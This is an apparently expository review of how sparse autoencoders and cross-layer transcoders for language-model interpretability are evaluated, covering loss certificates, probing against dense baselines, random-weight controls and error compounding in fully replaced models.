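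Massive activations also distort judgements about which features matter. Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point. Most of them represented parts of PC1, which an SAE can reconstruct from many different sets of features. Someone who interpreted the highest-ranked features would therefore mostly be studying features that arose by chance in one training run.

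### A certificate based on the spliced model

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper limit on a language model's average loss from measurements of the model run through an SAE. If the limit is low enough, they say that the SAE supports certification of the original model. The inequality is

```
loss(original) ≤ loss(spliced, restricted to known features)
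                 + average |change in loss|
                 + Δ × mismatch rate
                 + sampling margin
```

The known features are those that became active on a separate set of calibration text. The original model's loss can't exceed the spliced model's loss plus the difference between them, which gives the second term. Restricting the SAE to known features has no effect unless an input activates an unknown one. The mismatch rate is the share of inputs that activate unknown features, and on those inputs the loss can change by at most Δ, the width of the range of possible losses. The sampling margin accounts for the error from measuring these quantities on a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

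The argument requires a bounded loss, but −log *p* has no upper bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution before computing the loss. This smoothing raises the loss on ordinary tokens by at most 1 bit and limits it on very unlikely ones. It also shrinks the difference in loss between the original and spliced models on every token.

A certificate is non-vacuous if it is below the loss from uniform guessing. The table gives losses in bits, with certificates based on 10,000 test sequences. The stricter version must hold for every set of known features of the same size.

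| Model and layer | Original loss | Spliced loss | Certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 10.42 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 12.42 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 13.74 | 16.97 |

All three models pass. The models, SAEs and layers all differ, so the table doesn't show that larger models are harder to certify.

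Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit, 5.50 bits for Llama. The certificate is useful only as a test of the SAE, and the pass mark is low. If splicing raises the loss on every sequence, by *g* bits on average, the first two terms add up to the original loss plus 2*g*. With complete feature coverage and unlimited data, Llama would pass if *g* were less than 5.84 bits, half the distance between its original loss (5.29) and the loss from uniform guessing (16.97). When deletion is as bad as uniform guessing, this is the same as requiring more than 50% loss recovered.

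Results from different layers of Llama-3-8B show that a pass can mean little. The original model has a loss of 5.29 bits and answers 63.4% of questions correctly on HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing the most sensible continuation. Loss recovered again uses uniform guessing as the baseline, which is an illustrative assumption because deletion could raise the loss by more or less than this. The last column gives the certificate's value with unlimited test data, and a value above 16.97 fails.

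| Layer | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | KL (bits) | Agreement | HellaSwag | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 11% | 12.05 | 0.8% | 27.3% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 16% | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 41% | 7.70 | 14.7% | 30.6% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 53% | 5.93 | 18.1% | 40.3% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 71% | 3.87 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 78% | 2.96 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 10.72 |
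| 28 | 7.84 | 78% | 3.06 | 49.6% | 56.2% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 92% | 1.11 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 passes even though the spliced model's top prediction differs from the original model's on nearly two-thirds of tokens. Layer 16 narrowly fails, but only because 5.2% of its inputs require unknown features, which adds 0.88 bits. With complete coverage, it would pass with the two models' top predictions agreeing on 18% of tokens.

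Even in the best row, layer 30, the loss recovered of 92% overstates how well the model's performance is preserved. Splicing in the autoencoder there changes the top prediction for one token in three. Accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, falls from 70.5% to 61.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model loses 42% of its advantage over chance.

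Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal gave a model the premises that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage, and that Mira is a violinist, followed by the unfinished sentence "Mira is not completely". The original model continued with "silent", and so did the model with an SAE spliced in at layer 24. With the SAE at layer 12, the model predicted an exclamation mark.

To find out why the early layers do badly, the researchers compared the original and spliced models' predictions at successive layers after the splice. The differences started larger after early splices and grew sharply as later layers processed the error, whereas after late splices they stayed almost flat. GPT-2 Small showed much less variation between layers, so Llama's pattern isn't a general rule.

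### Active features at test time

The Llama results may also be poor because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested the Llama SAEs with fewer active features than they had in training. They kept 64 active features in every test so that the three models would have equally sparse codes. The Llama SAEs had been trained with 192, so each reconstruction lost two-thirds of the features that the decoder was trained to combine. The GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs had been trained with a penalty on the scores and no fixed number of features.

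The number of active features mattered much more for Llama than for GPT-2. At the main test layer, Llama needed about 774,000 sequences to pass the stricter certificate with 16 active features, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. GPT-2 needed 4,000 with 16 features and about 2,000 with more. The near-zero agreement at Llama's early layers may therefore be partly an artefact of the test. Testing those layers with all 192 features would show how much.

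Other work confirms that SAEs don't always work well when *k*, the number of active features, changes after training. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error usually predicts the increase in loss well among SAEs of different sizes, but may not after such a change. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports that when a standard SAE trained with 128 active features ran with fewer, many more features became almost inactive. It proposes a training loss that covers many values of *k* at once, which reduces the problem.

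Short test passages could bias the results in the opposite direction. SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start of a passage more easily than later ones. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used sequences of only 32 tokens, and Gao and colleagues used 64 for GPT-4, so the errors might be larger on longer passages in both cases.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested whether it matters which feature receives each score. They kept every score but assigned it to a different, randomly chosen feature, and the change in loss grew substantially in all three models. They note that this doesn't establish that the features are interpretable, because a meaningless dictionary would also fail if scrambled. A more demanding test is to compare a trained SAE with one whose feature directions are random.

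### Why splicing sometimes lowers the loss

Splicing an SAE into a model can lower its loss. Wang and colleagues found this in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in tokens over several steps. In the early layers of one such model, Dream-7B, SAEs with few active features reduced the loss on masked tokens. The effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right.

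Because of the link between loss and KL divergence, no change to a model's probabilities can lower the average loss if they already exactly match how often each token appears in each context. A reduction therefore shows that the original probabilities were inaccurate on that data and that the SAE happened to correct some of the error. One plausible reason is that the early activations of a heavily masked passage contain a lot of noise, which a few features can't reproduce, but Wang and colleagues don't test this.

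Loss recovered exceeds 100% when the model has a lower loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction than with its original activations. This isn't evidence of a better explanation, just as it isn't when extracted rules correct a network's mistakes.

Average loss can hide damage on some tokens because improvements on others offset it. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, splicing in the autoencoder raised the average loss by 0.92 bits, but the average absolute change in the correct token's log probability was 1.40 bits. Smoothing may account for some of the difference. The rest would come from tokens on which the spliced model did better than the original.

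### The structure of SAE errors

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE reconstruction errors are far from random noise, so a small increase in loss may not mean that the SAE has found everything important. They tested hundreds of SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and fitted linear maps that predicted each error from the original activation. The predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

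When a small SAE reconstructs a token badly, a larger SAE usually does too. An average score doesn't show this, because the features may describe most of a text well but consistently fail on the same passages.

Engels and colleagues divided the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a linear part, which a linear map can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers they studied, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size for a fixed number of active features. They suggest that the linear part contains features the SAE has not yet learned and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. When they trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and produced less interpretable features.

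Both parts of the error raised the loss in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless. A slower, more careful search for the best combination of features reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that some of the missing information is easier to find elsewhere in the model.

These results bear on whether larger dictionaries will close the gap. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, but adding features won't be enough if the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues had already found that their reconstruction errors fit a curve that levels off above zero, and suggested that some of the activation might be unstructured noise. Neither study proves that some error will always remain,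 since both extrapolate from SAEs of limited size and a particular design.

Engels and colleagues cite an experiment by Gurnee in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work, the difference disappeared when SAE errors were compared with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. A language model is much more sensitive to such changes than to arbitrary noise, so a random change of equal length is too mild a baseline for judging what an SAE has missed.

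## Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features, with random controls

Splicing an SAE into a language model tests the reconstruction, which combines all the active features. Researchers often want to use features individually, such as using one to detect harmful requests. To test whether features suit this purpose, they train classifiers on the feature scores and compare them with classifiers trained on the original activations.

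### Probes on activations and on features

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add the results. A dense probe uses every entry of the activation vector, while a sparse SAE probe uses only the scores of a few features, often between 1 and 128.

Both kinds of probe learn to predict labels that people chose. So an accurate probe, like an accurate retrained head, shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it.

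An SAE computes its feature scores from the activations, so the scores can't contain information that the activations lack. An SAE probe can beat a dense probe only if the features make the right pattern easier to learn. If one feature fired on harmful requests and on nothing else, a probe could find it from a few examples and would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

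### SAE probes on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each prompt. For the SAE probes, they fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the 16 or 128 features whose average scores differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

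They trained five kinds of probe on the activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They measured each probe's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example.

Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked one method for each task by its score on validation data, then measured it on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test scores shows how much SAE probes would add for someone who already has the baselines.

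With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did no better under harder conditions.

| Setting | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No average gain |
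| Shifted data | Test prompts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", one feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have suggested that the feature worked in both languages.

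Weak baselines can also make SAE probes look better than they are. Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat dense probes on one data set when they used each feature's highest score anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt. Adding a baseline probe that also used the whole prompt cut the figure to 8.7%.

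The most favourable case for SAEs involved CoLA, a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A feature that fires on ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of them. On those disputed sentences, the single feature matched the vote most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then logistic regression. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the single feature must have done worse on the sentences with correct labels. A one-feature detector has little capacity to learn anything, including the annotators' mistakes. The researchers could also find mislabelled sentences by inspecting the cases where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

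### Detecting harmful intent

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, the detection of harmful requests from users. Some training prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. The new data came from other collections and used different jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as requests for synonyms of the text's key words.

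The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The sparsity of the probes doesn't explain all of this. Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction, so it could use everything the SAE had kept. Its AUC was still lower than that of the probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. The SAE had therefore lost or distorted information that matters for this task, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have shown almost none of the damage.

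The SAE did help clean the data. In an early version of the experiment, an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Removing such accidental differences presumably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's value. The team still decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing these and several other disappointing results.

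The researcher Sam Marks objected that probing is the wrong test. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that the "true" features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both probing studies, replied to Marks that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap means that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection applies to probes restricted to a few features. The probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had no such restriction and still did worse, which supports Nanda on this task.

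Marks thinks it is fairer to let people use their understanding of the features, for example by excluding those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their shifted tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the loss from the shift.

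### Results more favourable to SAE features

Some later work on images does favour SAE features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers on SAE features generalised better to new kinds of images than classifiers on the original embeddings, except with a ResNet. The researchers trained the SAEs on ImageNet before fitting the classifiers, and suggest that this made the classes easier to separate. The gain might therefore come from extra exposure to relevant images rather than from the sparse features themselves.

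The same work counted features that match broad categories in a hierarchy of concepts. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 had a match score above 0.99, while none of the 61,440 original features did. The SAEs have some advantage because they have eight times as many features, but the original features had no matches even at a threshold of 0.75.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a contrasting result on Imagenette, another image data set. A linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with a TopK SAE and 0.752 with a ReLU SAE. The classifier made more use of labels than the feature combinations did, so only part of this difference is due to the SAEs.

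*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that we shouldn't give up on sparse features just because a dense probe does better, since linear probes also fail in some cases. It tested activations that represent more features than they have dimensions, with some pairs of features never appearing together in the training data. For example, the training data might contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the unseen pairs, but sparse coding, which searches for the best small set of features separately for each input, recovered the features. The features in this data were known, whereas in real language models nobody knows the correct features or how many there are.

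### Decoder-preserving SAEs

If an SAE can lose information that a probe needs, one remedy is to penalise that loss during training. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, does this for all linear probes at once. Let *X* be a table with one row of activations for each of *n* tokens, and let *X̂* be the SAE's reconstruction of it. The method uses ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights:

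```
K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

Readout distortion = ‖K_X − K_X̂‖² / ‖K_X‖²

Training loss = α × reconstruction error + γ × readout distortion + sparsity term
```

Multiplying *K_X* by any list of labels gives the predictions of the best ridge probe for those labels. The readout distortion therefore measures how much probe predictions change, averaged over all possible labels, when researchers refit the probes to the reconstruction. During training, Deshpande estimates this distortion from random labels, so the method needs no annotated data.

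This objective gives small directions relatively more weight than reconstruction error does. If the activations have a total squared size of *s* in some direction, leaving it out adds *s* to the reconstruction error but only (*s*/(*s* + *n*λ))² to the unnormalised distortion. If *n*λ = 1 and two directions have sizes of 100 and 4, the larger one matters 25 times as much for reconstruction error but only 1.5 times as much for the probes (0.98 against 0.64). Ordinary SAE training therefore puts little weight on keeping the smaller direction, even though a probe could read it nearly as well as the larger one.

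The loss still needs the reconstruction term. Rotating all the activations would leave every refitted probe's predictions unchanged, so the distortion would be zero. But the model's later layers couldn't process the rotated activations correctly.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with the new term in one SAE of each pair and without it in the other. The new term reduced distortion on held-out data by 10.6% to 11.4% and slightly lowered reconstruction error. Deshpande had chosen the smallest weight γ that reduced distortion by at least 10% in a preliminary run, which partly explains the size of this gain. A larger weight reduced distortion by about 24% but raised reconstruction error by 7%.

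The new SAEs did better on average on random sets of labels, with clearly better results in 67% to 69% of cases and clearly worse results in 9% to 10%. These labels have no meaning, so the result doesn't establish that probes for human concepts improve. In a test on Pythia-160M with 60 families of concepts, probes limited to five features had a slightly lower AUC with the new SAE, by 0.004.

With the frozen head, the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text was 1% to 3% lower than with the standard SAEs, but accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower on a task that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to. An SAE can therefore preserve more information for new classifiers while disrupting a computation the model already performs.

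### Synthetic data with 3,200 known features

Probing results are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows a language model's true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by constructing artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active in each sample, with varying strengths. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody could do for a real model.

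When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. Three other types (JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits active features per batch instead of per sample, had close matches in its dictionary for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, how often a feature appeared ranged from about 1 sample in 16 to 1 in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

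Some features occur much more often than others, which helps explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all occurrences. An SAE that found only these could explain about half of the variance and approximate some of the rest by combining the wrong directions.

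Explained variance still has some use. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. The last column gives the average similarity between each true feature and its closest match in the dictionary, where 1 is a perfect match.

| SAE type, 20 active features | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
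| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

Explained variance ranks the four types correctly here, but it is misleading as an absolute measure because 80% sounds high for a dictionary that resembles the true features so little.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues couldn't check for true features, so they asked whether SAEs with random parts would score as well as trained ones. If they do, a high score can't be evidence that training found the model's features. The test resembles the use of random concept directions in concept bottlenecks, but it keeps only part of the SAE random. There are three designs:

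| Design | What is random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction | When each feature fires, and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern that each feature responds to | The threshold for firing, and the feature's direction |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The starting direction of each feature | When each feature fires, and its direction within about 37° of the start |

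The main experiments used SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. In the paper's headline results, frozen SAEs nearly match trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a written description of a feature to predict which passages activate it. Causal editing tests whether changing some features alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, researchers copy feature scores from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

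Each of these headline figures comes from the best frozen design for that measure, and no single design does well on every measure. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs.

| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
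| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on single-feature probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Probing and causal editing both have baselines of about 0.5. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.22 and the frozen-decoder SAE by 0.19. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail to alter the target fact but preserve all the others. The frozen-decoder SAE's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Editing barely worked in those cases, so the near-equal scores are weak evidence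 about either kind of SAE.

Across three layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, better single-feature probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Each design had only three runs, so a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that the designs are equal.

### What a soft-frozen SAE can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder gives the paper's most striking results, but it is the least random of the three designs. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying that close to any starting point. They infer that the SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions.

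That calculation rules out an exact match but not a substantial partial one. If *r* is the random starting direction and *f* is a true feature at right angles to it, training can reach

```
d = 0.8r + 0.6f
```

This direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given feature, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a large part of every direction. Its encoder, which determines when each feature fires, is trained without this constraint. This may be why its features are so easy to interpret, since a description of a feature depends on when it fires.

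Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit by raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, while the single-feature probing score hardly changed (0.66 to 0.64). At 0.95, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a true feature.

The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, but the version in the table still reflects some of the model's structure because it draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and single-feature probing from 0.69 to 0.67. The probing score is still high for directions that contain no information about the model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate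 with almost any concept.

In their own probing tests, Delisle and Tan use a probe on 20 randomly chosen active features from a trained SAE as the control. Comparing results with this control shows how much selecting relevant features helps. The benefit of learning the directions is measured with a different control, a frozen decoder.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

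In many settings, SAEs on the random and trained models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction quality. The differences were larger for the smallest models. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

A random network can produce interpretable features because it still gives each token a consistent vector. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires only on "dog", which a language model will describe accurately. Heap and colleagues confirmed that this consistency matters by running a control in which fresh noise replaced the embeddings every time a token appeared, and interpretability scores were close to chance.

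They also explain mathematically why sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. If an input is a sparse combination of features, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The feature directions change, but the same few features stay active. In toy experiments, small random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features would, while features in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. An average interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference, and may even favour simple features because they are easier to describe.

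Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Anthropic's researchers found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and a 2024 study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models of chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful idea such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare in the data, so sparsity alone doesn't lead an SAE to find it.

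### SAEs, metrics or both

Near-equal scores for trained SAEs and random controls are evidence mainly against the metrics. If a random dictionary or an SAE trained on a random network can score high, a high score doesn't show that an SAE found what the model learned, though it may have. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models fail to find learned features. They note that an SAE may even be describing a random network correctly, since such a network does little besides preserve the identity of tokens.

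The evidence against the SAEs themselves comes from other experiments. Three of the four SAE types failed on artificial data with known answers, and Google DeepMind's SAEs lost information about harmful intent that a dense probe could extract.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude more than their evidence supports when they say that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. They draw this conclusion because frozen TopK SAEs also came close to trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But if the standard metrics can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

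According to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, interpretability researchers including Marks accepted the random-network result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring method. Smith and colleagues identify a related weakness in averages that count every feature equally, and recommend weighting each feature by how often it fires. With equal weighting, an SAE could score very well by devoting most of its dictionary to specific pairs of words, even if a few uninterpretable features that fire constantly did most of the reconstruction.

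Another possible defence is that SAEs represent concepts through groups of features, so tests of single features miss what training adds. Korznikov and colleagues respond that frozen SAEs also stay competitive when probes use five features. But their results give the defence some support. For BatchTopK, the trained SAE's lead over the best frozen design grew when probes used five features instead of one, from 2.9 to 5.2 points in the main layer, from 4.8 to 7.1 in the later layer of Gemma, and from 1.4 to 2.6 in Llama.

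How damaging these results are depends on what people expected of SAEs. In the exchange with Marks, one co-author of the Google DeepMind work compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can suggest hypotheses about a model without finding the "true representational directions" inside it. Marks agreed, and added that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation have good reason to be disappointed.

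## Language models with every MLP layer replaced by transcoders

Transcoders are meant to describe how a language model computes its activations, whereas an SAE describes only the activations at one point. Because each transcoder approximates an MLP layer, researchers can replace all of a model's MLPs at once and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. Errors can build up much more in this test than when researchers splice an SAE into a single layer.

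### How a transcoder differs from an SAE

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders as the same kind of network with different targets. An SAE is trained to reproduce its input activations, while a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

Suppose an MLP writes an "Austin" direction whenever its input contains both "Texas" and "capital". An SAE trained on the MLP's output could learn an "Austin" feature, but the feature wouldn't show what in the input led to it. A transcoder feature could add the strengths of "Texas" and "capital", and fire and write "Austin" only if the total is above 1.5. If each has a strength of 1 when present, the feature fires only when both are present. Its weights describe a step the MLP might be performing.

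Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate than SAEs at reconstructing an MLP's output. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs of the same design on FLUX.1, an image generator. In all six places tested, the transcoders matched the MLP's output about as closely as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly more closely, even though the SAEs received that output as their input.

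### The cross-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Language models often amplify the same feature over many layers, and a CLT can represent it once instead of many times. *Circuit Tracing* gives these equations, where *x_l* is the residual stream at layer *l* and *y_l* is the true output of the MLP there:

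```
Features at layer l:   a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)
Predicted MLP output:  ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l a_k      (summed over layers k = 1 to l)
Training loss:         Σ ‖ŷ_l − y_l‖²              (summed over layers)
                       + λ Σ tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ a_i) (summed over features i)
```

The last term keeps most features inactive. It grows with a feature's activation and the size of its decoder weights, then levels off because tanh never exceeds 1.

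A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with 17 MLPs needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders. Hanna and colleagues note that CLTs give sparser explanations but are harder to train.

### Half of the test prompts

To run a model with its MLPs replaced, researchers change two steps at each layer and leave the attention layers to run as usual:

1. At the input to the MLP, they compute the activations of the CLT features that read from that layer.
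2. At the output, they overwrite the MLP's result with the sum of what the features from this layer and all earlier ones write there.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers replaced all 17 MLPs in 18L, an 18-layer research model, with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their largest CLT had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With this CLT, the model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features. Per-layer transcoders did worse, as did a version that kept only the original model's most active neurons.

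The researchers sampled short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. To remove "boring" tokens, they kept only cases in which 18L predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%.

Removing the original model's confident predictions makes the test harder. If the model gives its top two tokens 45% and 40%, a small error can reverse their order, but it is unlikely to displace a token with 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the top token stays the same on about 50% of prompts from the Pile. The share could be quite different on unfiltered text, where the original model makes many confident predictions and many mistaken ones.

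The prompts include only tokens that 18L predicted correctly, so the replacement model agrees with 18L exactly when the replacement is right. Its 50% agreement is therefore also its accuracy, 50 points below 18L's 100%. An unrelated language model that predicted half of these tokens correctly would also score 50%. Because the test includes none of 18L's mistakes, it can't distinguish a model that imitates 18L from one that is good at predicting text.

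### How errors compound

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its inputs include the effects of its own earlier errors. An error in the first MLP's output changes the residual stream that every later layer takes as input. Attention then mixes information across tokens slightly differently, and later features receive inputs unlike those in training, which makes their outputs even less accurate.

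Small errors at each layer can add up to a large error. If each of 17 replacements independently left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50). Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a result for one layer is weak evidence about a fully replaced model.

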